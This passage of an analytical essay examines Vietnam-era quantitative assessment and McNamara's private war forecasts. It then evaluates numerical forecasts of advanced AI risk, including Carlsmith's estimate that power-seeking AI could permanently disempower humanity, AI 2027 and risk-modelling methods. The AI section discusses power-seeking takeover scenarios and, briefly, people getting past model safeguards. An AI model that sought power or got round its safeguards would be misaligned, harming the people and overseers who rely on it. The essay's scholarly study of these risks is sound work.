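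The researchers began with a detailed questionnaire and planned to analyze the answers statistically, but they decided the material did not suit this approach and switched to longer, freer conversations. In December 1964 and January 1965 they briefed both Westmoreland and the American ambassador, as well as officials in Washington, including McNaughton, whose office was paying for the work.

By then a second phase had begun under Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on the Soviet Union. The new team wanted to know how different weapons and operations affected the guerrillas' morale. *User's Guide to the Rand Interviews in Vietnam* (Davison, 1972) lists two of Gouré's reports from August 1965, one on the effects of military operations and one, written with a colleague, on the Viet Cong's vulnerabilities. Gouré was far more hopeful than his predecessors. He concluded that American bombing and artillery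 were wearing the guerrillas down, which supported the policy Washington had just adopted.

Konrad Kellen, who succeeded Gouré, read the interviews very differently and doubted that the enemy would break. Gladwell's *Saigon, 1965* plays an interview in which Kellen recalls finding Gouré "extremely partisan" in favour of the South.

The change may have causes other than bias. Between the two reports the United States had started regular bombing and sent in ground troops, so morale may really have fallen. The question had also changed. Prisoners will talk about the French and the landlords when asked why they joined, but about aircraft when asked what frightened them. Defectors are also a poor guide to the men who stayed. There was no agreed way of weighing the answers, so the conclusions depended heavily on who was reading them.

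### Who started the fights

The theory of the crossover point assumed that American troops controlled how many men the enemy lost. The Systems Analysis office tested this assumption in 1967 by reviewing detailed accounts of 56 firefights from 1966.

| How the fight developed | Number |
|---|---|
| Enemy attacked troops as they landed | 7 |
| Enemy attacked a defended American position | 17 |
| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving American unit | 13 |
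| Americans came upon a dug-in enemy by surprise | 7 |
| Americans knowingly attacked a dug-in enemy | 3 |
| Americans ambushed the enemy | 5 |
| Both sides met by chance | 4 |

The analysts judged that the enemy had willingly stood and fought in the first five groups, which made up 47 fights, or 84 per cent of the total. In 37 fights, the enemy had attacked first. Two writers had collected these accounts and may have preferred dramatic fights, but an Army study of a different set of battles found that the enemy started 88 per cent of them.

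Enthoven told McNamara in May 1967 that the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese could probably hold their losses to about 2,000 a week, well below what they could replace, whatever the size of the American force. They started most of the fights, so they could reduce their losses by fighting less often. American forces had grown by 23 per cent during 1966, while enemy losses had risen by only 13 per cent. Enthoven was surprised that MACV had left the enemy's control over its losses out of its case for more troops, since MACV had admitted to McNamara that the enemy could refuse to fight.

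Falling enemy losses were an ambiguous sign of progress. American commanders could not tell whether an enemy who stopped fighting was too weak to go on or was waiting for a better moment, according to a HistoryNet review of a book by the historian Gregory Daddis.

In September 1968 the office ran a statistical test on monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968. The number of enemy attacks accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in enemy deaths and 87 per cent of the variation in American deaths. The number of large allied operations accounted for almost none of the variation in enemy deaths. The analysts concluded that the enemy held the initiative.

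The Army staff objected that the two measures were not comparable, because an operation counted once whether it included one fight or a dozen. They also thought that a side that uses the initiative mainly to avoid combat does not really have it. Thayer prints the office's reply that this might be true of a war like Korea, but not of one in which the enemy was trying to outlast the Americans.

The office had the stronger argument about strategy, but the Army was right about the statistics. The number of days that allied battalions spent on operations, used instead of the number of operations, accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in enemy deaths. The period also included the Tet offensive of early 1968, when attacks and deaths on both sides rose together, and a few such months can produce a high correlation by themselves. The pattern was much weaker in the central highlands and on the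 nearby coast. The evidence from the 56 firefights is more convincing because the analysts had read how each one began.

### Too much analysis or too little

Critics often blame the failure to understand the war on McNamara's love of numbers. Kinnard became disillusioned with the demand for quantitative signs of progress. Enthoven and Smith argued in *How Much Is Enough?* that the war had suffered from too little systems analysis. Time's *Too Little McNamara?* quotes their view that "no one insisted on systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war." Their office had produced pilot studies that questioned the body count, and had shown that even if the inflated figures were correct, the enemy had enough men to fight for years. By their account, the Joint Chiefs dismissed this work.

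In 1967 analysts in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office used numbers from MACV, the U.S. command in Vietnam, to show that MACV's strategy would probably fail. They recommended sending no more troops than the government had already approved. They also invited criticism, which the planners of the SIOP, the U.S. nuclear war plan, had not allowed. The office sent about 350 copies of its monthly report to commanders, diplomats and intelligence officers, and printed rebuttals.

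The defence is weaker on timing and influence. The monthly report started only in January 1967, almost two years after American ground troops arrived, and carried a notice on its first page that it did not necessarily reflect the Secretary of Defense's views. McNamara settled the troop request with a compromise that the *Pentagon Papers* label "Slightly More of the Same". More analysis would have helped only if someone had been willing to change the strategy in response.

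*Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable 2012), a RAND study of Vietnam and Afghanistan, criticises centralised assessment, in which headquarters adds up numbers from very different places, and favours assessments that keep the local context. With the hamlet grades, for example, an adviser might know that a hamlet was quiet because the guerrillas were using it to rest, but Saigon would receive only a letter grade. War on the Rocks similarly describes dozens of reporting systems and a mass of data that nobody could interpret without a clearer strategy.

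Connable's criticism and the analysts' defence conflict less than they seem to. In the firefight study, the analysts read narratives, which kept the context, before they counted anything. Enthoven's case against more troops also relied on things he could not count. He described the war as a race between building a South Vietnamese nation and losing the American public's support, and he thought nationalism held the North together.

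But local knowledge did not guarantee a sound answer either. RAND's interviewers spent hours talking with the people they were studying and still reached opposite conclusions about morale. The Systems Analysis office had the different advantage of not running the operations it assessed, whereas a brigade commander who reported few enemy dead made his own performance look poor.

### Targets and loyalty

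The body count might have been a tolerable rough measure if nobody's career had depended on it. Once commanders became responsible for producing a high number, they could do so by winning fights, by seeking fights that served no other purpose, or by inflating the figure, and headquarters could not tell which they had done. The harm went beyond false reports, and one of the generals Kinnard surveyed shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died "on a body-counting mission".

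Hanoi could exploit the target too. Enthoven suspected that the North Vietnamese would keep their losses low enough to bear but high enough to tempt Washington into sending more troops, until American voters turned against the war.

In 1967 the hamlet grades had not yet become a target in the same way, which may be why Pool and colleagues found so little deliberate inflation. They warned that this could change as the system became more prominent, and urged MACV to judge its advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress. But even with honest grading, the problem of what to grade remained. The advisers agreed fairly well with other observers about guerrilla attacks, but their grades for how well the government managed the hamlet's affairs had zero correlation with those from the villagers' interviews.

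Pacification was supposed to settle whether villagers would side with the government, but they had good reason not to commit themselves. In Operation Fairfax, three American battalions joined three South Vietnamese ones to secure an area near Saigon. They killed fewer than one guerrilla per American battalion per day, and most of the Viet Cong's local organisation moved away for a time. The Americans made many friends, but the Systems Analysis office reported that most villagers were reserving judgment until they knew the Viet Cong had left for good.

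## Private doubt and public confidence about Vietnam

Body counts and hamlet grades were poor guides to the war, but McNamara doubted that the United States could win soon even before hamlet grading began. In November 1965 he gave even odds that sending many more American troops would only produce a larger stalemate. He recommended sending them anyway. The public did not learn of his odds until 1971, when newspapers published parts of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history he had commissioned.

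### The decisions of 1965

McNaughton, who handled Vietnam policy for McNamara, assigned percentages to the American aims in his draft of 24 March, *Plan of Action for South Vietnam* (Hostos Community College, 1965). He gave 70 per cent to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands and 10 per cent to a better life for the South Vietnamese. Two weeks later, Johnson said in a speech at Johns Hopkins University that the objective was South Vietnam's independence and that the United States wanted nothing for itself. McNaughton's exact percentages were arbitrary, but they show that he ranked the aim closest to Johnson's public one last.

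By summer 1965 the Viet Cong were winning. In a draft reproduced as *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, McNamara called the chances of a favourable settlement small under present conditions. He listed three options: withdraw on the best available terms, hold on with about 75,000 troops, or substantially expand the military effort. McNaughton asked the military to study whether expansion could guarantee a win, and to show "how badly the conclusions might be thrown off" if an assumption was wrong.

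*U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers declassified in 2011, describes the calculation that followed. The planners assumed that in each of South Vietnam's four military regions the enemy could attack with five battalions at any one time, a regiment of four and one separate battalion. They also assumed that a four-to-one advantage would probably bring victory. They would therefore need 80 battalions (5 × 4 × 4), or 96 if the enemy had a sixth in each region. The answer depended heavily on how fast the enemy could recruit and infiltrate, which the planners hardly examined. McNaughton had suggested suitably pessimistic assumptions, but the Pentagon historians thought that a study group expected to take a "positive attitude" was bound to ignore them.

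In his final memorandum of 20 July, McNamara wrote that his programme stood "a good chance" of achieving an acceptable outcome within a reasonable time. Johnson approved a force of 175,000, but on 28 July he announced 125,000 and said more would follow as needed.

The outlook soon worsened. In early November McNamara and Johnson discussed a draft that proposed a pause in the bombing of North Vietnam, followed by heavier bombing and more troops. It gave even odds that the United States would face "stagnation at a higher level" in early 1967. Later that month American troops fought North Vietnamese regulars in the Ia Drang valley. Westmoreland then reported that the enemy was adding fifteen battalions a quarter while the United States planned to add seven. Even with the planned reinforcements, the allied advantage in battalions, 2.8 to 1 that month, would fall to 2.1 to 1 by the end of 1966.

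McNamara told reporters in Saigon on 29 November that the United States had stopped losing the war, though he expected a long one. The next day he wrote in a memorandum to Johnson that nothing could guarantee success and that American deaths might reach 1,000 a month, according to RallyPoint's *McNamara warns Johnson that communists are gaining strength in South Vietnam*. He recommended about 400,000 troops for 1966 and perhaps 600,000 for 1967. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume III* records that Johnson saw both this memorandum and a revised version of 7 December.

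Johnson paused the bombing at Christmas and presented the pause as a search for peace. McNamara had hoped it might lead to talks, but it was also meant to build support for the tougher steps planned for January. In a memorandum held by the LBJ Library, Bundy told Johnson that "peace-lovers" would support those steps "a whole lot more" if a pause came first.

### From doubt to the Press Club

The October 1966 *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recalled the even odds of the year before. The military position was somewhat better than McNamara had expected, but pacification had "if anything gone backward", and he put the odds of reviving it at less than even. He called success within two years "a mere possibility". According to the State Department's *September 19–November 27*, an officer on the White House staff found this "exceedingly and excessively pessimistic",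 so at least some officials were sincerely more hopeful.

McNaughton drafted McNamara's next major statement of doubt, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* of 19 May 1967. Westmoreland had estimated that the war could last five years with the forces already approved, three with 100,000 more men and two with 200,000 more. McNamara expected neither victory nor defeat, whether or not the extra troops were sent, and proposed adding 30,000 at most. He also proposed announcing that the United States had already offset North Vietnam's intervention and would "have achieved success" once South Vietnam held elections in September. He explained that if the plan worked, the definition of success would have changed by then. The Joint Chiefs saw an "alarming pattern" of retreat from American objectives and recommended dropping the memorandum.

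On 1 November 1967 McNamara advised Johnson to stop bombing the North, add no more troops and hand more of the fighting to the South Vietnamese. That month the administration brought Westmoreland home to report progress, and on 21 November he told the National Press Club in Washington that "the end begins to come into view". Within ten days Johnson had announced that McNamara would leave for the World Bank. At the end of January communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive.

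McNamara's public statements were seldom plainly false. His *Notes Prepared by the Secretary of Defense (McNamara)*, from May 1964, record that the South Vietnamese government had lost 200 villages since September, about 12 per cent of those it had controlled. That week he repeated his predictions of ultimate victory to reporters but said it was "not going to come soon", according to Realtime 1960s' *McNamara pushes increased U.S. support in Vietnam*. By late 1965 he had reason to warn Americans that the war might not be won.

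### Did bad data deceive them?

If officials had believed their own figures, their private forecasts would have been about as hopeful as their public ones. That explanation fits Westmoreland, who thought he had reached the crossover point in March 1967, meaning that enemy losses exceeded replacements. It fits McNamara less well. In his May 1967 memorandum, he accepted that the fight against large enemy units was going well and repeated the claim about the crossover point, but he used it to argue against Westmoreland that the existing force should be enough.

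McNamara came home from Saigon more worried after the Ia Drang campaign of November 1965, although the casualty figures would have encouraged someone who trusted body counts. HistoryNet gives 305 American dead and an American estimate of 3,561 North Vietnamese dead, a ratio of almost twelve to one.

### Did they escalate to avoid losing?

Ellsberg, who had worked for McNaughton in 1964 and 1965, argued in a 1971 essay that presidents had seldom expected their latest step in Vietnam to win the war. He said they followed two rules, which were to avoid losing South Vietnam before the next election and to do no more than that required. He called the result a stalemate machine. *The Irony of Vietnam: The System Worked* (Gelb and Betts 1979) similarly concluded that policymakers had understood the war's prospects. Leslie Gelb had directed the work on the Pentagon Papers. The subtitle means that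 the government had produced realistic assessments and kept to its aim of preventing a communist victory, even though the policy failed.

If this account is right, gloomy forecasts should appear beside recommendations to escalate, as they do in McNamara's papers of November 1965. Johnson's remarks from March 1965 also fit. The historian Basha i Novosejt reports in *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions* that Johnson said nothing would be "as bad as losing" but that he did not "see any way of winning".

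Treating McNaughton's percentages as points in a score shows how such a choice could seem reasonable. A stalemate that avoids defeat and keeps China out scores 90 out of 100, even if life in South Vietnam does not improve. Withdrawal followed by a communist victory might score zero. Escalation then scores higher than withdrawal even if it is certain to end in stalemate, so a more accurate forecast of stalemate would not change the choice. The choice could change if escalation was likely to end in defeat anyway, or if the score included the people who would die, whom McNaughton's three percentages left out.

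Ellsberg's second rule fits the record less closely. According to the Pentagon Papers' *Phase I in the Build-up of U.S. Forces*, officials agreed in mid-1965 neither to leave nor to settle for a stalemate. That November McNamara thought keeping troops at roughly the existing level would lead to a compromise, which he rejected as probably unstable and hard to defend at home. If he was right about the instability, more troops may have been the minimum needed to avoid losing later. But he was also trying to get a better result than the one he thought most likely.

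### Did they stay silent to keep their influence?

James Thomson, an Asia specialist who left the White House staff in 1966, offered another explanation in The Atlantic in April 1968. He described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials stayed quiet about one decision to keep their influence over the next. He added that the administration tamed its dissenters by giving them a regular hearing. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against escalation so often that colleagues treated him as a devil's advocate.

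Officials in such a trap would be franker in their diaries than in their recommendations. McNaughton kept a diary without McNamara's knowledge. Basha i Novosejt quotes an entry in which McNaughton favours withdrawing under "the best possible cover" and places McNamara among those who would "fight hard and bargain out". Yet McNaughton's official drafts of 1965 had helped to prepare the escalation. Philip Taubman told Stanford (2025) that the diary for 1966 and 1967 also details McNamara's private misgivings. He and his brother William used it for their biography, *McNamara at War* (Taubman and Taubman, 2025), in which they argue that McNamara concluded the war was unwinnable weeks after urging Johnson to send hundreds of thousands of troops, and then failed for two and a half years to press for withdrawal.

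"Unwinnable" is stronger than anything in his 1965 memoranda, in which he gave even odds of a stalemate. But these may not be a full record. Ellsberg in effect told Basha i Novosejt's readers to distrust such papers, saying that Pentagon staff wrote drafts knowing that other people might see or leak them, and sometimes argued for ideas they thought terrible.

Thomson's explanation accounts for McNamara's recommendations better than for his forecasts. McNamara held back advice to leave Vietnam, but he gave Johnson the odds in writing more than once, and told him that sending 300,000 or 400,000 men without knowing what they would achieve was "a terrible risk and a terrible cost".

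Wanting influence also cannot explain why he stayed quiet after he left office, when he had little to protect. In a later interview, he rejected the idea that an official may put a duty to the nation above his duty to the president, and said that officials have to "subordinate" part of their own views. That reasoning rests on loyalty, and it would have kept him silent even if he had expected to have no influence.

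### McNamara's account in 1995

In his 1995 memoir *In Retrospect*, written with VanDeMark, McNamara said that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong", but he described their errors as failures of judgement rather than of values. According to a review in the CIA's journal, he listed basic questions that the government had left unanswered: whether losing South Vietnam would seriously threaten American security, what the war would finally cost, whether it could succeed, and, if success was unlikely, whether neutralisation or withdrawal deserved careful study.

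McNamara's critics focused more on his silence than on his reasoning. About two-thirds of American deaths in the war came after the end of 1967. Howell Raines responded to the memoir in a *New York Times* editorial, writing that McNamara's regret could not "balance the books for our dead soldiers" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Robert McNamara Came to Regret the War He Escalated*).

The documents also weaken McNamara's claim about the questions. In 1965 he listed withdrawal first among his own options, and McNaughton asked whether the United States could be sure of winning. The claim is easier to defend if McNamara meant that nobody worked through the answers. His draft named withdrawal as a choice, but the military's study was about how many battalions it would take to win.

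### What better models could have changed

McNamara's private forecasts were not uniformly good, but the gloomier ones held up well.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 1965 | About 500 Americans killed a month by the end of the year | 545 killed in November |
| July 1965 | The American public will support the war | By May 1967 McNamara found it "increasingly unpopular" |
| November 1965 | American deaths may reach 1,000 a month | About 950 a month in 1967, from all causes |
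| November 1965 | Even odds of stagnation at a higher level in early 1967 | Heavier fighting and no end in sight |

Johnson would therefore have learned little new from a better model of the fighting. He had a greater need for an estimate of how much damage losing would do, and whether that damage would grow. McNaughton gave the country's reputation 70 per cent of the weight without any evidence of how much a withdrawal would harm it. In July 1965 Ball argued that a larger commitment would make failure more humiliating. He judged humiliation more likely than success "even after we have paid terrible costs", in a passage that Famous Trials reproduces from the Pentagon Papers. Analysts could not have calculated the damage to American alliances precisely, but they could have compared leaving in 1965 with leaving after several years of war.

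Publishing the estimated odds of success might have mattered more than making them more accurate. There was a serious argument for secrecy, because McNamara's strategy depended on persuading Hanoi that it could not win, and admitting doubt would have encouraged Hanoi to hold out. But by October 1966 McNamara believed that Hanoi was already waiting for the Americans to tire. By then, confident public statements were doing little to mislead Hanoi, while Congress and the public still lacked the forecast.

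Publication might not have ended the war. Most members of Congress supported it in 1965, and American troops stayed in Vietnam for almost two years after the Pentagon Papers appeared. But publication would at least have exposed an assumption that people could question without advanced analysis. Basha i Novosejt reports that McNamara's budgets assumed the fighting would end by 30 June of each fiscal year, which he admitted to senators was "somewhat arbitrary". In early 1966, Congress was therefore considering a budget that assumed the war would be over by mid-1967, while Johnson had a memorandum giving even odds of a deadlock that year.

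## Numerical forecasts and risk estimates for advanced AI

In November 1965 McNamara gave even odds of a stalemate in early 1967, a forecast he could soon check. People who study advanced AI also make numerical forecasts, but many concern systems that nobody has built or disasters that may never happen. Some forecasters multiply the probabilities of successive steps towards a catastrophe. Others extend trends in what AI can do to estimate when it will reach a given level of capability. Since 2025 some researchers have also adapted the risk models that engineers use for reactors and aircraft.

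### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate made by multiplying probabilities comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates how likely it is that AI systems with flawed objectives will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these probabilities to get the chance that all six would hold.

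Two years later the company Good Judgment put the same premises to its "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) gives their median answers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power become feasible | 65% | 80% |
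| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
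| Product of the six | about 5% | about 0.2% |

When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps, small changes in those probabilities make a large difference to the result. Six steps at 80 per cent each give 26 per cent (0.8<sup>6</sup>), while six at 70 per cent give 12 per cent and six at 90 per cent give 53 per cent. Adding ten points to every step roughly doubles the result, and few people can tell whether their confidence in a claim about 2070 is 70 per cent or 80 per cent.

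When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for his premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. Setting his first two premises to 100 per cent and leaving the others unchanged would give about 10 per cent, though he did not say that this was his reason.

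Carlsmith, like Kahn, thought that numbers would communicate his views better than words such as "significant risk". Readers who doubt one of Carlsmith's premises can change its probability and multiply again, which Kahn's readers could not do.

### Dependent and missing steps

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the method itself lowered the estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people like to look reasonably uncertain, so they assign each step a probability near one half. Multiplying those probabilities gives about 1 in 64 for six steps and 1 in 8 for three, whatever the subject.

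He also thought that forecasters don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless, with a 90 per cent chance of each of six steps, or careful, with a 50 per cent chance of each. The average chance of any single step is 70 per cent, and multiplying six of those gives 12 per cent. But the true chance of all six is the average of 0.9<sup>6</sup> and 0.5<sup>6</sup>, which is 27 per cent. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless, which makes the next step more likely.

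Carlsmith replied that some arguments need many things to be true, and that stating them in fewer premises can hide this. He had tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again came to about 5 per cent. This is only weak evidence against the charge of bias, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. He conceded more on dependence between the premises, saying he had been considering a higher figure for the fifth because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to lose control altogether.

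Catastrophes can also happen by routes the premises leave out, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted that the product of his probabilities was a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. Soares expected these routes to add more, but he mostly disagreed about the premises themselves. His figures for the three-step version were 85, 95 and 95 per cent, or 77 per cent overall. His quick estimate using all six steps was 69 per cent, a difference of eight points, which is much smaller than the gap between his 77 per cent and Carlsmith's 5.

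A harder problem is deciding whether survival or catastrophe should be the outcome that requires a long list of conditions. In Soares's example, survival requires enough time to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, humanity's chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, raised a similar concern in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith answered that people might well survive without all three of Soares's conditions. Soares and Carlsmith could both multiply correctly and still disagree, because they had different views of what happens by default.

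The superforecasters' answers give some support to the complaint about multiplication. They put the overall probability at 1 per cent when asked for it directly, five times the result of multiplying their probabilities for the individual premises. Part of that gap may be an artefact of using medians, since the product of a group's median answers need not equal its median overall answer.

The superforecasters thought dangerous systems more likely than Carlsmith did, but they expected people to contain them. They gave the first three premises together a 42 per cent chance, twice his figure, but gave the last three only 0.5 per cent, against his 25 per cent. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view, partly because superforecasters have less of a track record on long-range questions and partly because he regarded the last premise as largely a matter of ethics.

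### Cotra's comparison with the brain

Carlsmith's first premise depends on how fast AI improves. Open Philanthropy had already asked Ajeya Cotra, in 2020, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, an explainer on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

Cotra first estimated how much computation training such a system would take, using comparisons with the human brain and biological evolution. She then projected how much computation developers could afford each year and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. This produced a range of dates, centred on the 2050s, for when developers could afford enough computation. The starting point was GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, which took about 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

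One defender of the report wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that it was the largest input into his timeline apart from trust in other people's judgment. By 2022, Cotra had moved her estimate to about 2040. A February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten described many of her assumptions as impressively accurate but said a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

The error most likely lies in Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years. To illustrate how much this rate matters, suppose human-level AI needs a million times more computation than anyone can afford, which is about 20 doublings, and the affordable amount doubles every two years. If algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the gap closes in about 22 years. If they halve it every year, it closes in about 13.

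A better figure for algorithms would not necessarily have given Cotra a better date. Someone choosing a dozen uncertain inputs can usually see what answer they produce, and may stop adjusting them when the answer looks respectable. McNamara's thresholds for assured destruction show how this can happen, since they changed but always fitted a force of 1,000 missiles.

### From METR's task lengths to AI 2027

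Later forecasters preferred to start from what AI systems could do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times human experts on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To forecast a milestone from this trend, an analyst picks the horizon that would amount to reaching it and counts the remaining doublings.

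METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now uses a second version of the test, which has more tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, estimates that time horizons on that version have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires 7.4 doublings, or more than four years at the old rate and a little over two at the new one.

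The horizon also depends on the success rate an analyst requires. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of fourteen and a half hours but an 80 per cent horizon of about one hour. The mix of tasks also affects the horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 models would have horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* describes a more basic difficulty, which is that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models.

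The most widely read forecast based on METR's data was *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. *AI 2027* is a story, supported by technical appendices, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors considered 2027 the median date, but they thought it plausible.

One appendix estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply. The simpler of its two models started with AI that could complete tasks taking a person 15 minutes, with 80 per cent reliability, and assumed that this task length would initially double in 4.5 months. Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks taking 10 years, while Nikola Jurkovic put the figure at a month and a half. They gave about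 a 40 per cent probability to the doubling time staying constant and about 40 per cent to each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. The model then allowed for AI speeding up research, and thousands of runs with varied inputs produced a range of dates.

### The curve and the data

A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised this model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), mainly for its accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. The table applies this calculation to three targets, without allowing for AI speeding up research.

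| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month and a half of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 10 million years of work | 36 | 163 months | 44 months |

On the accelerating curve, making the target a million times harder delays the date by only seven months. Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the target looks enormous, but it also has little effect on the date. The forecast depends mainly on the 10 per cent figure, which the original version treated as certain, much as Paxson's choice of bomber depended on assuming a single strike.

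METR's 11 data points were too few to show which curve the time horizon follows. When titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, the fits were barely distinguishable. Yet by 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

Another problem was that the model, when run backwards, implied that help from AI had made AI research 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of that speedup was 3 to 30 per cent.

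The forecasters replied that they preferred their second model, which began with a benchmark of research engineering. But titotal found that the code did not use the curve they had fitted to the benchmark, and instead used dates they had chosen themselves. Lifland said they had considered the curve when choosing the dates, and agreed to make this clear. He also dropped one argument for acceleration, accepted that a widely shared graph did not represent the model, and allowed the 10 per cent to vary in a new version. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform*, the team reported that fixing an error in the research speed-up made the model fit the past much better, though it did slightly worse on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.

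*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* objected that titotal demanded too close a match with past data. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* agreed with titotal that the curve was suspect but defended using imperfect models. The AI 2027 forecasters called their model the "least bad" available and noted that publishing it had let others find its faults. That is a good reason to publish a model, and SAC's planners would have benefited from such a critic. But the data still gave little reason to choose that curve over the alternatives.

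METR's later measurements did show faster growth than the old trend. The forecast of some acceleration may have been right, even though the evidence given for its exact shape was poor.

### Risk models from reactors and aircraft

Some researchers have turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries developed, to estimate how likely AI is to cause harm and how it might do so. Forecasting a date for superhuman coding does not provide these estimates. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the events that can start an accident, trace each sequence of failures to its end, and use failure rates to estimate how often each sequence will happen and how bad it will be. The landmark example was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

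*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a similar procedure. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from each of these features to possible harms, and backward from each harm to the features that would make it possible. They then estimate likelihood and severity along each path to produce a set of risk levels, and record the reasoning behind them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also draws on nuclear and aviation practice.

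Much of this is an improvement on a single number for catastrophe, because each path includes particular failures that someone can look for. But the rates are hard to estimate. If 500 people a year ask a model for help with a serious attack, 2 per cent get past its safeguards and 1 per cent of those succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If somebody then publishes a trick that gets half of the 500 past the safeguards, the figure rises to 2.5 a year. Cooling pumps fail through wear, not because people share ways to make them fail, and engineers have long records of how often it happens.

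*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identifies a deeper difficulty with the classical method, which assumes that engineers can broadly foresee how a system will fail. An AI model may acquire abilities its developers did not plan, so the list of paths to failure may omit the one that matters. Carlsmith's premises may have the same gap. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* itself holds that the most dependable assurances about advanced AI will be provable ones.

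### Forecasts that have come due

No one can score Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate yet, and a single outcome in 2070 would be weak evidence about whether 5 per cent was a better estimate than 10. Forecasts of AI progress can be checked sooner, and several had reached their target dates by late 2026.

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged in 2025 that it could pass for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the years since. Cotra has underestimated AI progress more than once, first with the dates she gave in 2020. On 14 January 2026, she published forecasts for that year. The next month, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that those for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative".

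*AI 2027* predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in the summer of 2026 the project raised this estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. The project considered the section on coding in early 2026 very accurate, but China had not merged its AI projects as predicted, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

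These scores call for some caution because the forecasters graded themselves and dropped some older predictions between the two assessments, so part of the improvement may come from the change in what they counted. Outsiders have also given them some credit. FutureSearch, which had expected superhuman coders later than these forecasters did, wrote in 2026 that the scenario had once felt far-fetched but that many of its details now seemed close to reality.

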